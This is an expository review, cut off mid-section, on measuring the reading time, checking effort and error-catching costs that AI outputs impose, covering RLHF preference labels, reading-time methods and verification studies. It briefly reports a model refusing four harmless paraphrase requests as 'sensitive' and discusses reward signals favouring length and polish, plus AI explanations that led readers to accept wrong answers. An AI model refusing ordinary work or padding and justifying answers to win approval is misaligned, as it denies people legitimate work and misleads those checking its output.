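# Measuring the reading time, checking effort and mental workload that AI outputs impose

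## What an AI output costs its reader, and why preference ratings leave it out

Reading and checking an AI output takes time and mental effort. Most such outputs are text and code that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write on request. Researchers study the time and effort involved by timing people, counting the errors they catch, and asking them how demanding the work was. Much of the training of AI systems relies on people's ratings of outputs, but a rating can leave out the time and effort that later readers will need.

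A retail chain might want to tell its 500 branch managers whether they may refund a customer who has lost the receipt. An AI system drafts two answers, both with the correct rule and the same two exceptions. The first is 200 words long. The second is 600 because it also restates the question, recounts the history of the policy, repeats the exceptions in a table and ends with a summary. Every manager has to read whichever draft the chain sends and check it against the written policy, since a wrong refund comes out of the branch's budget. If the longer draft takes each manager two more minutes, together they spend nearly 17 extra hours and get no additional guidance.

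### The parts of reader cost

Reader cost has four parts: reading the output, deciding what in it to check, checking it, and correcting what turns out to be wrong.

An AI answer can be entirely true and still leave the reader to find the part they asked for. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests models on 1,024 questions that each have several correct explanations, and asks for only one kind, such as the economic causes of the fall of Rome. On the simplest questions, GPT-5 covered 92.5% of the requested lines of explanation, but only 44% of the lines it included had been requested. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts, answers became 29.5% shorter on average but mostly kept the same mix of requested and unrequested explanations. The study scored the answers and did not time readers, but its results are a reason to treat word count as an imperfect proxy for reading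 effort.

Few readers test every statement, so they have to choose which ones to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI results at least sometimes, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Checking on suspicion saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it fails when all the errors in an output look right.

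Readers check an output by comparing its claims with a source, running its code or redoing its sums. A quarter of the respondents described checking results against other sources, often through a search engine. The time this takes depends partly on the output. For example, a reader can confirm a quotation that comes with a page number faster than an unsourced paraphrase.

Correction, the fourth part, happens only when the check finds an error. The reader may fix the error by hand, ask the system again, or redo the work. Studies that report decision time, the time from seeing an output to judging it, capture the first three parts but not correction. Users also spend time writing the request and waiting for a reply, but this happens before there is anything to read.

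### Missed errors as a separate outcome

Readers can always reduce their effort by checking less. One of the survey's respondents explained not checking by saying, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Low reader effort is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also count the errors that readers missed.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from three companies' filings that would take 90 minutes to compile by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Judged on time alone, the second analyst does better, but has left both errors in the brief for someone else to find.

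Lijo proposes reporting two quantities side by side. Let T be the worker's time and D equal 1 if the finished work still contains an error, with the subscript A for work done with the AI tool and B for work done without it:

- time saved: τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]
- excess errors: δ = Pr(D_A = 1) − Pr(D_B = 1)

Time saved and extra errors can be combined into one measure once somebody knows how long an error takes to deal with. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. A wrong figure in a board paper has different consequences from a wrong colour on a slide, so it makes sense to leave this estimate to the people who know the stakes.

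A reader who trusts an AI output too much spends less effort checking it and misses more errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, with no human participants. When the reviewer's instructions gave the drafting system's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs.

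### Reader cost and the cost of generating text

The price of producing an output is a poor guide to the time and effort needed to use it. Simon (1971) made the general argument in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, where he wrote that "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient" and suggested that his friends recalculate the price of their newspaper with their reading time included. Caulfield reproduces the passage in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018).

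Language models have widened the gap between the effort of writing a text and the effort of checking it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, measures this gap for machines only. Two leading models wrote articles for 1.2 to 1.4 US cents each, while an AI agent spent 17 to 18 cents fact-checking each one, mostly on web searches. For the cheapest models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. These figures cover computing and search for articles that are false by design, and they can't be converted into minutes of human work.

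Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses an economic model of scientific publishing to work out how readers would respond to such a gap. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. Let ρ be the probability that the paper is right, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of verification. Verifying beats ignoring when ρV ≥ c, and beats trusting when (1 − ρ)D ≥ c. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, papers are worth verifying if their chance of being right is between 20% and 90%. At c = 0.5 the range narrows to between 50% and 75%, and at c = 2/3 it vanishes. As papers become easier to write, readers must divide the same attention among more of them, so c rises and the share of papers that anybody verifies falls towards zero. Kuhle doesn't support the model with data, and the model predicts the opposite if verification becomes easier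 faster than writing does, in which case readers check more.

### Preference rewards and RLHF

Developers shape the behaviour of language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward learned from human judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages:

1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on example requests with good responses.
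2. Human raters see a request with two responses and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score. This score is the preference reward.
3. Developers train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

The second stage usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to request x, the predicted probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

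Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response over another is 50% when their scores are equal and about 73% when the first scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices raters made. The score does not reflect a property of the responses that neither influenced those choices nor correlated with one that did.

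According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the two responses and the label, often with a timestamp. They usually lack the rater's time on task and workload. Even if a rater found one response much harder to read than the other, the label would show only which one they preferred.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

The rating procedure does not require a rater comparing the two refund drafts to read either one to the end. A rater who skims both spends hardly more time on 600 words than on 200, and one who never opens the refund policy spends no effort on checking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that time pressure encourages snap judgments, although they did not test skimming itself. They also point out that "helpful", a common criterion in rating tasks,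 may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater can apply any of these meanings without considering how long the answer takes to verify.

Using careful raters does not solve this problem. A rater who reads every word spends the extra two minutes once, while the chain's managers spend them 500 times in total. The rater chooses on the managers' behalf but loses none of their time, and the label does not record how many of them there are.

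Raters may also take length as a sign of quality, often with good reason. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared methods of human evaluation, the longer of two outputs was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so length and quality were almost impossible to separate. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which used AI judges instead of human raters, longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of what it required. But length made little difference between two families of models, whose average scores were practically equal, at 0.875 and 0.868, although one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. Those judges worked from a list of criteria. A rater without one has less protection against wordiness, and earlier work summarised in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) found that rewarding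 length alone reproduced most of the gain from RLHF. Polish may mislead in a similar way, as with the table in the longer refund draft, which looks like care but adds no information.

Preference ratings can still reflect the time and effort an output demands of its reader. A rater irritated by padding will pick the shorter draft, though the longer one may deserve to win if the additional text contains useful analysis. But the label records only which draft the rater chose, so nobody can tell from it how much weight, if any, the rater gave to the reader's time.

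### Outputs that nobody audits

Some errors in AI outputs come to light later, as when code fails a test or head office reverses a refund. An employer or developer can then count the errors and weigh them against the time saved. A literature summary or a risk assessment may never be tested this way, in which case the reader's own check is the last one. Lijo's δ requires an independent audit of the finished work by someone who does not know whether the worker used AI. Without that audit, the only measure left is time taken, and an analyst who skips the check will look better on it than one who does the check.

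The effort of checking also determines how many errors survive. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks a draft, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is present, R is the minutes needed to repair it, and c is the minutes lost later if it is missed. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A worker who knows the AI's error rate and minimises total minutes, including those lost later, lets errors through at the rate κ / (c − R). As long as the AI's error rate stays above this level, improving its accuracy saves the worker time but does not reduce the errors left in the finished work.

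With R = 10, c = 600, κ = 5 and an AI that gets 5% of drafts wrong, the worker checks for about nine minutes and lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. If the drafts are twice as hard to check (κ = 10), the worker checks for longer, about eleven minutes, and still lets more errors through, in 1.7% of drafts. The exact figures depend on the exponential detection curve, and nobody has yet tested the model on people.

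A worker could reasonably stop checking once the AI's error rate fell below the threshold. In the first example, establishing that with 95% confidence would take 352 audited drafts, all error-free. This evidence is unavailable where audits are impossible. Preference ratings cannot replace it, because a rater who does not verify the answers does not learn which one is right or which would be easier to verify.

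### Intrinsic and extraneous load

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and others developed in educational psychology from the 1980s, helps separate effort that an output's author could spare the reader from effort that comes with the subject. The theory starts from the fact that working memory can handle only a little new information at a time. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, define intrinsic load as the load from the material's complexity, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what the presentation makes the person do. With either draft, a manager who knows the refund policy well faces less intrinsic load than a new manager. The table that repeats the exceptions adds extraneous load for both, because each has to work out that it contains nothing new. A classic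 experiment found a similar effect with a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs: learners did better with the diagram alone than when a text repeated it. The theory is about learning, so applying it to checking AI outputs extends it, but it explains why two answers with identical content can demand different amounts of effort.

A study of the two refund drafts would have to measure how long the managers take, how accurately they judge whether a draft is right, and how hard they find the work. Time has to be measured alongside accuracy, as the example of the two analysts shows. Effort needs its own measure because two managers can reach the same correct verdict in the same time, and one may be far more tired at the end.

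## Measuring reading time

The simplest way to estimate how long a branch manager needs to read a refund draft is to divide its word count by a typical reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal speed, but that is at the fast end of Brysbaert's range.

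At the average speed, 300 surplus words take one reader about 76 seconds. For 1,000 readers, the cost is

1,000 × 300 / (238 × 60) ≈ 21 hours.

The total would be about 17 hours if everyone read at 300 words per minute and 29 hours at 175. Reading the 400 extra words in the longer refund draft would take each manager about 100 seconds, most of the two minutes in that example.

This calculation assumes that people read every word once at their ordinary pace, so it overestimates the time for readers who skim and underestimates it for those who check. Some old reading tests reviewed by Brysbaert suggest how much slower checking can be. Students read short paragraphs and marked a word that did not fit, which resembles looking for an error. They read about 309 words per minute with primary-school texts. With college-level texts, the average was 212 on one test and between 130 and 154 on another,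 but these tests also ran longer, so harder text may not explain the whole difference.

Word counts also can't show whether one draft takes longer to read than another of the same length, so researchers have to time people reading both.

### Page timers

A page timer records when a page opens and when the reader moves on. It needs a few lines of code and no equipment, and it works with any layout, so a study can time thousands of people on outputs as they would normally see them. But it also counts time when the reader isn't reading, such as during a phone call.

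Software can remove some of this dead time. TaskMaster, an add-on for online surveys described by the Association for Psychological Science, separately counts the time when a page is open but the person is using another tab or program. However, a manager reading an AI output may change tabs to look up the refund policy, and TaskMaster would count that check as time off task because it does not record where people go.

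Another option is to treat a long pause as absence. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recorded people as idle after 30 seconds without mouse or keyboard input. Someone reading the 200-word refund draft at average speed needs 50 seconds and may not touch either device, so subtracting idle periods could remove real reading time.

Page times are also skewed, with most people finishing within a fairly narrow range and a few taking much longer. Slides on the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM) website give completion times for 23,023 people who took a survey designed to last about 15 minutes. The median was 14.2 minutes and the mean 15.8, but individual times ranged from 1 to 86 minutes. Read, Wolters and Berinsky (2021), in *Racing the Clock*, describe survey response times as extremely skewed and point out that slow responses are hard to interpret. A slow time may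 come from careful reading or from a distraction.

Skew can change which of two layouts looks quicker. *Designing for Understanding* (2026) measured how long people looked at a privacy policy. The average was 5.9 seconds (standard deviation 16.3) when tabs divided the text and 6.2 seconds (standard deviation 8.6) when highlighting marked the important parts. But in a rank-based test, which a few extreme times hardly affect, times were significantly shorter with highlighting. Researchers often report medians because extreme times hardly affect medians either. An employer estimating total hours still needs the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of readers. The median will understate the total if the slow readers really were reading.

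Researchers can screen out people who answer too fast to have read the page, but too strict a cut-off also removes people who did read it. The FCSM slides cite a rule for surveys that sets the minimum time at 300 milliseconds per word, or 200 words per minute. The average reader in Brysbaert's review takes 252 milliseconds per word, so this rule would screen them out. The rule makes more sense for survey questions, where the time includes choosing an answer.

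Even an accurate page time is not enough to tell how much of a text someone read, or how carefully. A person who spent thirty seconds on the 600-word refund draft could have skimmed all of it or read the first fifth carefully.

Reading time also does not prove that the reader took anything in. Mei and colleagues asked 62 people to write an announcement or an advertisement for a roommate with GPT-5.4, which took them almost 22 minutes on average. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about facts in their own finished text. They got 74% of 1,187 questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Among facts that had been on screen for longer than the median time, people recognised an estimated 82% if they had also done a lot with the passage, such as returning to it or revising it, and 75% if they had not.

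The same study tested how well computer models could predict which facts people would recognise. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a recognised fact above a missed one, so guessing scores 50%. A model that used ordinary records such as exposure time, scrolling and pointer activity scored 62%, and one that used the text and its context but no behavioural data scored 65%. The researchers' own model tracked what the writer did with each fact through the chat and successive drafts, and it scored 81%. These participants were writing as well as reading, so they produced more behavioural data than the managers would.

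### Revealing the text piece by piece

Self-paced reading measures how long a reader spends on each part of a text. The screen shows one word or phrase at a time, the reader presses a key to replace it with the next, and the time between presses is recorded. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) illustrates the method with the sentence "The faithful employees understood the technical contract would be changed very soon". Readers tend to think at first that the employees understood the contract, and slow down at "would be changed", where this interpretation fails.

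The method is cheap because it needs only a keyboard, but readers cannot go back to earlier text. This is a serious limitation for studying AI outputs, because a reader checking a claim may want to compare it with an earlier one. The method also seems poorly suited to tables, because the reader can see only one cell at a time.

Self-paced reading times are noisy. People press the key quickly and their hands lag behind their reading, so a difficult word often slows the presses for the words after it, an effect psychologists call spillover. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) compared language models' predictions with human reading times from self-paced reading and eye tracking. The predictions explained close to 60% of the variation in eye-tracking times, even for words far into a sentence, but almost none of the variation in self-paced reading times after about 25 words.

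A newer method, Mouse Tracking for Reading, lets readers return to earlier text. The text is blurred except for a small area around the mouse pointer, which the reader moves along the lines. According to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), reading times measured this way correlate strongly with those from eye tracking and self-paced reading. Participants in that study received £3.75 for a median of 25 minutes, or £9 an hour, so paying 100 readers the same amount would cost £375.

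*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking while people read longer texts and made preference judgments. The tracking could show whether a rater had read both answers before choosing, which the usual preference label does not record. In a survey after a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, seven complained that it slowed them down and five were neutral. The slowdown makes these times better for comparing two drafts than for estimating how long either would take to read at work. Because the method blurs text, readers also cannot take in headings and tables at a glance, so it is a poor test of whether formatting saves time.

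### Eye tracking

Eye tracking leaves the whole text visible. Readers' eyes pause on one spot (a fixation), typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds, and then jump to another (a saccade). A camera records where the eyes point, and software assigns each fixation to a word. Adding up the durations of all the fixations on a word gives its total reading time. Researchers can also separate the first fixation, which reflects how quickly the reader recognises the word, from later ones, which show where the reader went back.

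Eye tracking this precise usually requires participants to come to a laboratory, where researchers calibrate the tracker for each person. The recorded gaze position can drift during a session, so a fixation appears to fall on the line above or below the one the person was reading. Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) recorded gaze 2,000 times a second in *EMTeC* and still had to correct this drift by hand.

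*Readability Research* (2021) points out that looking at a word does not guarantee reading or understanding it. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking* (2022) also notes that eye movements do not reflect retrieval from memory. If a manager checks a refund rule in a draft against what they remember of the policy, an eye tracker may not show that work.

Reading time also depends on what readers believe about a text. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), people read news articles that AI systems had edited or partly written. For the edited articles, total fixation time was 26% longer when a one-line label disclosed the use of AI than when a detailed label did. Rereading such a short label can't account for the difference, so people probably read the articles themselves differently. A study comparing two AI outputs therefore has to tell readers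 the same thing about both.

### How people read AI answers

A few studies have tracked the eyes of people reading AI outputs. Bolliger and colleagues recorded 107 native English speakers reading texts by three language models, including stories, poems, summaries and news articles. The recordings are useful for studying machine-written prose, but the participants had not asked for the texts and did not have to make any decision based on them.

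*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) studied reading in a setting closer to the way people use chatbots. In it, 24 people read pairs of answers to the same request and chose between them. The answers were short, averaging 58 words, and participants did not fixate on about half of the words, though skipping words is normal in reading.

The researchers also compared answers labelled as preferred in the original dataset with those labelled as rejected. People spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The preferred answers contained significantly more words, so the rejected ones did not necessarily take longer to read overall.

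Webcams make larger studies possible, with some loss of accuracy. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded crowdworkers' gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second while the workers questioned language models about topics of their choice. The researchers required calibration accuracy of at least 70%, and checked how much of the gaze fell on the answers and whether participants could summarise the conversation. They removed 24 of the 83 workers, leaving 59.

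On average, readers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread parts of them. With longer answers, they moved forward more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Some readers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. The study required at least three questions and 90 seconds per topic, so people using a chatbot for their own purposes may read less.

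Chang and colleagues also found that mouse position is a reasonable substitute for gaze position only in longer answers, where people have to move the mouse to scroll. In short answers, the two were only weakly correlated.

### Predicting reading time from the text

Recording people's eye movements for every new text is impractical, so researchers train models to predict reading times from the words. Once trained, such a model can be run on any number of outputs with little compute for each, and a developer could include its predictions in a training reward. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) built one such model, RoBERTa-RT, by adapting the language model RoBERTa to eye-tracking data.

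For each word, the model learns to predict the average time across readers. Let t(i, j, p) be the total time that participant p fixated on word j of text i, and P the number of people who read the text. The target is

r(i, j) = (1/P) × Σₚ t(i, j, p).

The training data contained 78,881 words from three collections of recordings:

- 20,364 words came from OneStop, in which 360 native English speakers read articles from *The Guardian*.
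- 56,410 words came from GECO, in which people read an Agatha Christie novel. Cekini and colleagues used only its 14 readers who spoke no language other than English.
- 2,107 words came from MECO, which uses short encyclopaedic texts. Here they kept only readers whose first language was English.

A single detective novel therefore supplied 72% of the training words. The OneStop articles are closer to what people read for information, but *Déjà Vu?* (2025) notes that their readers were recorded in a laboratory and had to answer a comprehension question after each paragraph. These readers had more reason to read carefully than someone glancing through a chatbot's reply.

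Cekini and colleagues tested the model on texts it had not seen. On six other OneStop articles, its predictions of the average time per word were off by 15.0 milliseconds on average, when the true mean was 192.8. On Provo, a separate collection of short passages read by 84 people, the error was 16.1 milliseconds and the true mean was 200.2. Both errors are about 8% of the mean. A much simpler model, which used 15 features such as the length, frequency and position of each word, had an error on Provo within half a millisecond of the first model's. Much of what a model can predict about reading speed may therefore come from fairly superficial properties of the text.

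From the predicted times r̂, the researchers calculated two quantities for a text of n words:

- predicted total time: T = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₙ
- predicted time per word: m = T / n

Padding can raise T without raising m, because the extra words may be short and easy. Replacing familiar words with technical terms can raise m even if the text doesn't get longer.

Predictability matters as well as length and familiarity. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

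S(wₜ) = −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 in base-2 logarithms, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. Many studies have found that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. A rare word can still have low surprisal. For example, "defibrillator" is uncommon but easy to predict after "the paramedic restarted his heart with a".

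### News articles and their AI rewrites

Cekini and colleagues used RoBERTa-RT to test whether AI writing takes longer to read than human writing with the same content. They took 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, and told GPT-5.6 Terra to paraphrase each one, keeping all substantive facts and adding none. The model refused four requests as sensitive, which left 496 pairs. The researchers estimated surprisal with a separate language model, OPT-125M.

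| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite | Average change within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.7% |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Relative frequency of words in English | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | −7.6% |
| Vocabulary diversity (MTLD score) | 103.0 | 134.7 | +31.8% |
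| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

The rewrites were about 15 words shorter, which saves 3.4 seconds at 230 milliseconds per word. But each of the remaining 496 words was predicted to take 3.5 milliseconds longer to read, which adds 1.7 seconds and cancels about half of that saving.

The vocabulary helps explain why. GPT-5.6 Terra used longer, rarer and more varied words than the journalists, and rewrites with larger increases in word length tended to have larger increases in predicted time per word (a rank correlation of 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the AI's words were also easier to predict from context (they had lower surprisal), and predicted time per word rose less in rewrites where surprisal fell further.

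The more GPT-5.6 Terra shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise. The rank correlation between the change in word count and the change in time per word was −0.46. Cekini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compression and reading time per word. The rise may be partly due to which words were cut. Short, common words such as "of" and "the" are easy to cut and quick to read, so removing them raises the average time per word even if the reader spends no longer on any remaining word. Shortening could also make a text denser and more tiring, but the correlation alone does not establish that.

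All these reading times are predictions, and nobody timed people reading the 496 pairs. The average difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is much smaller than the model's typical error on a single text, which is 15 to 16 milliseconds per word. Over a 500-word article, an error of 15 milliseconds per word adds up to 7.5 seconds, five times the difference in average total time between the originals and the rewrites. The model is therefore a poor way to decide which of two particular articles reads faster, and Cekini and colleagues draw conclusions only about averages over many pairs.

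The differences across the 496 pairs were too consistent to be chance, but averaging removes only random errors, not an error that affects all the rewrites alike. RoBERTa-RT was trained on data from people reading human prose. If it gives too much weight to long words, or too little to how predictable they are, it will overestimate the reading time of AI text in every pair. The difference was only 1.6% per word, so even a small bias of this kind could account for it.

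We can also learn little about chatbot answers from the comparison. The instructions ruled out the additions that made the longer refund draft slow to read, such as the history of the policy and the closing summary, whereas a chatbot determines how much to include. Chatbot answers often use headings, bullet points and tables, while RoBERTa-RT was trained on newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopaedic texts.

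Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran a small test of predicted reading times on chatbot answers, using an earlier model also based on RoBERTa. With an eye tracker, they had measured reading times per word that were 0.20 standard deviations longer for rejected answers than for preferred ones. The model predicted a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. For answers on which the participants had agreed, the measured difference rose to 0.26 standard deviations, but the predicted difference was no longer significant. They suggest that the model did worse partly because its training data did not include people evaluating chatbot answers.

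## Measuring how long people take to check an output and how many errors they catch

A branch manager who has read a refund draft still has to decide whether it is correct. Researchers can record decision time almost as easily as page time, by stopping the clock when the reader presses a button marked "correct" or "incorrect". They can also check whether the reader chose the right button. They need to measure both speed and accuracy, because people can nearly always judge faster if they are willing to make more mistakes.

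### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

The detection curve in Lijo's model, 1 − e^(−V/κ), gives a simple picture of what psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose two refund drafts each contain one error, which takes 5 minutes on average to find in the clear draft (κ = 5) and 10 in the muddled one (κ = 10).

| Minutes spent checking | Chance of finding the error in the clear draft | Chance of finding it in the muddled draft |
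|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 26% |
| 5 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | 86% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

If managers choose to spend 5 minutes on the clear draft and 10 on the muddled one, 63% find the error in each, so the drafts differ only in checking time. If they must stop after 5 minutes, the drafts differ in missed errors instead, because 63% still find the error in the clear draft but only 39% find it in the muddled one.

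A study that counts only errors could wrongly rank the muddled draft above the clear one. Managers might find the clear draft so easy to read that they stop after 3 minutes, when 45% of them have found the error, compared with 63% who find it in the muddled draft after 10 minutes. The same problem arises whenever people miss fewer errors by spending more time.

Researchers have three main ways of dealing with the trade-off:

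- **Free pace.** People take as long as they like, and researchers record both time and accuracy. This is closest to ordinary work, but the result is hard to interpret when one output is faster to judge and the other gets more accurate verdicts.
- **A deadline.** Everyone gets the same time for each output, and researchers record time-limited accuracy, the share of outputs that people judge correctly. This makes outputs easy to compare, but only at that deadline. If the deadline is too short, everyone guesses, and if it is too long, it makes no difference.
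- **A limited number of checks.** People get a long output and a fixed number of chances to verify something in it. Researchers record what they choose to verify, how long each check takes and whether the verdict is right. This suits outputs that are too long to check completely.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that a reader can make. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that people reject as wrong. A manager who accepts a wrong draft may pay a refund that the rules don't allow, while one who rejects a correct draft wastes time rewriting it.

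An accuracy figure means little unless we know what share of the outputs were wrong. Suppose one manager accepts 90% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones, and a stricter colleague accepts 70% of correct drafts and 16% of wrong ones. If 30% of all drafts are wrong, the first manager judges 81% of drafts correctly and the stricter one 74%. If 70% are wrong, the first manager's accuracy drops to 69% and the stricter one's rises to 80%, although neither has changed how they judge.

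The two managers may be equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones and differ only in how much doubt they tolerate before rejecting one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates this ability from this tolerance. It assumes that each draft gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct drafts tend to give a better impression than wrong ones, but some wrong drafts give a better impression than some correct ones. The reader accepts a draft when the impression is above some threshold.

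Let H be the share of correct outputs that the reader accepts, F the false acceptance rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The usual version of the theory, which assumes that impressions of correct and wrong outputs vary by the same amount, gives two measures:

- ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold for accepting: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

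When d′ is 0, the reader accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. When d′ is 2 and the threshold is neutral (c = 0), the reader judges 84% of each kind correctly. A negative c means that the reader leans towards accepting. Both managers have a d′ of about 1.5, but c is −0.5 for the first and +0.2 for the stricter one. Training in the refund policy might raise either manager's d′, whereas a warning that the AI often makes mistakes might raise only c, which would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

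### Free pace: three ways of supporting a check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of help for people checking AI answers at their own pace. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person checked five AI-extracted answers for each of three articles, such as where a study took place, what threatened the animal and what the researchers recommended. The articles described efforts to save threatened species and came from *The Conversation*, which publishes academics' writing for the general public.

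The AI system's 15 original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked the same model for plausible wrong answers and mixed them in. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong. For example, an article about the capercaillie, a large woodland bird, described the use of camera traps, but the planted wrong answer was drones with thermal cameras. One researcher edited the wrong answers to match the correct ones in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by style alone.

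Each person received one of three kinds of support, with 54 people in each group. The first group could open the full article as a PDF and search it. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The third saw an explanation by a language model. The instructions told this third group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The researchers had actually asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced an objection to a wrong one instead.

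The upper part of the table gives the published averages. The lower part contains approximate calculations from them.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| *Calculated:* false acceptance rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
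| *Calculated:* false rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| *Calculated:* d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *Calculated:* c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

People who saw AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. Time and accuracy alone don't show this overacceptance, and they make the explanation look like the best of the three. It cut the time by 45% compared with the full article, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The explanation would also rank first on time divided by accuracy, a common combined score.

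The false acceptance rate follows from the averages with a little algebra. Let A be accuracy, Q the share of answers accepted and w the share that were wrong. A correct answer affects A and Q in the same way, because accepting it raises both. A wrong answer raises Q if people accept it and A if they reject it. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves only the wrong answers:

A − Q = w(1 − 2F), so F = ½ [1 − (A − Q)/w].

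For the full article, F = ½ [1 − (0.857 − 0.715)/0.3] = 0.26. For the AI explanation, A is smaller than Q, and F = ½ [1 + 0.057/0.3] = 0.60. So people with the article accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, and people with the explanation accepted more than half. This difference is hard to see in the accuracy scores because most answers were right, and someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 70%.

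According to the signal-detection measures, the explanation mainly made people readier to accept answers. People with the explanation were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people with the full article, but they accepted 60% of wrong answers, compared with 26%. If they had used the same threshold for accepting an answer as the people with the article, they would have accepted about 29%. Their reduced ability therefore accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the increase, and their lower threshold for most of the rest.

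These d′ values are approximations from group averages, which can differ from the average of each person's own d′. They also assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. The false acceptance rates hardly depend on that assumption, but the d′ for people with explanations does, because they accepted almost every correct answer. If 28% of the answers they saw were wrong, their d′ would be about 1.6, and at 31% it would be about 2.0. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations reduced people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The increase in false acceptance is much more certain, because Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly on wrong answers and found that people with explanations did significantly worse than both other groups.

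### Why the explanation raised acceptance

Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation. Systems that gather information for a person often improve performance, while systems that also recommend a decision tend to make the person less likely to catch the system's errors. Retrieved passages leave the reader to compare the answer with the text, whereas an explanation supplies a conclusion that the reader has to look for reasons to disagree with.

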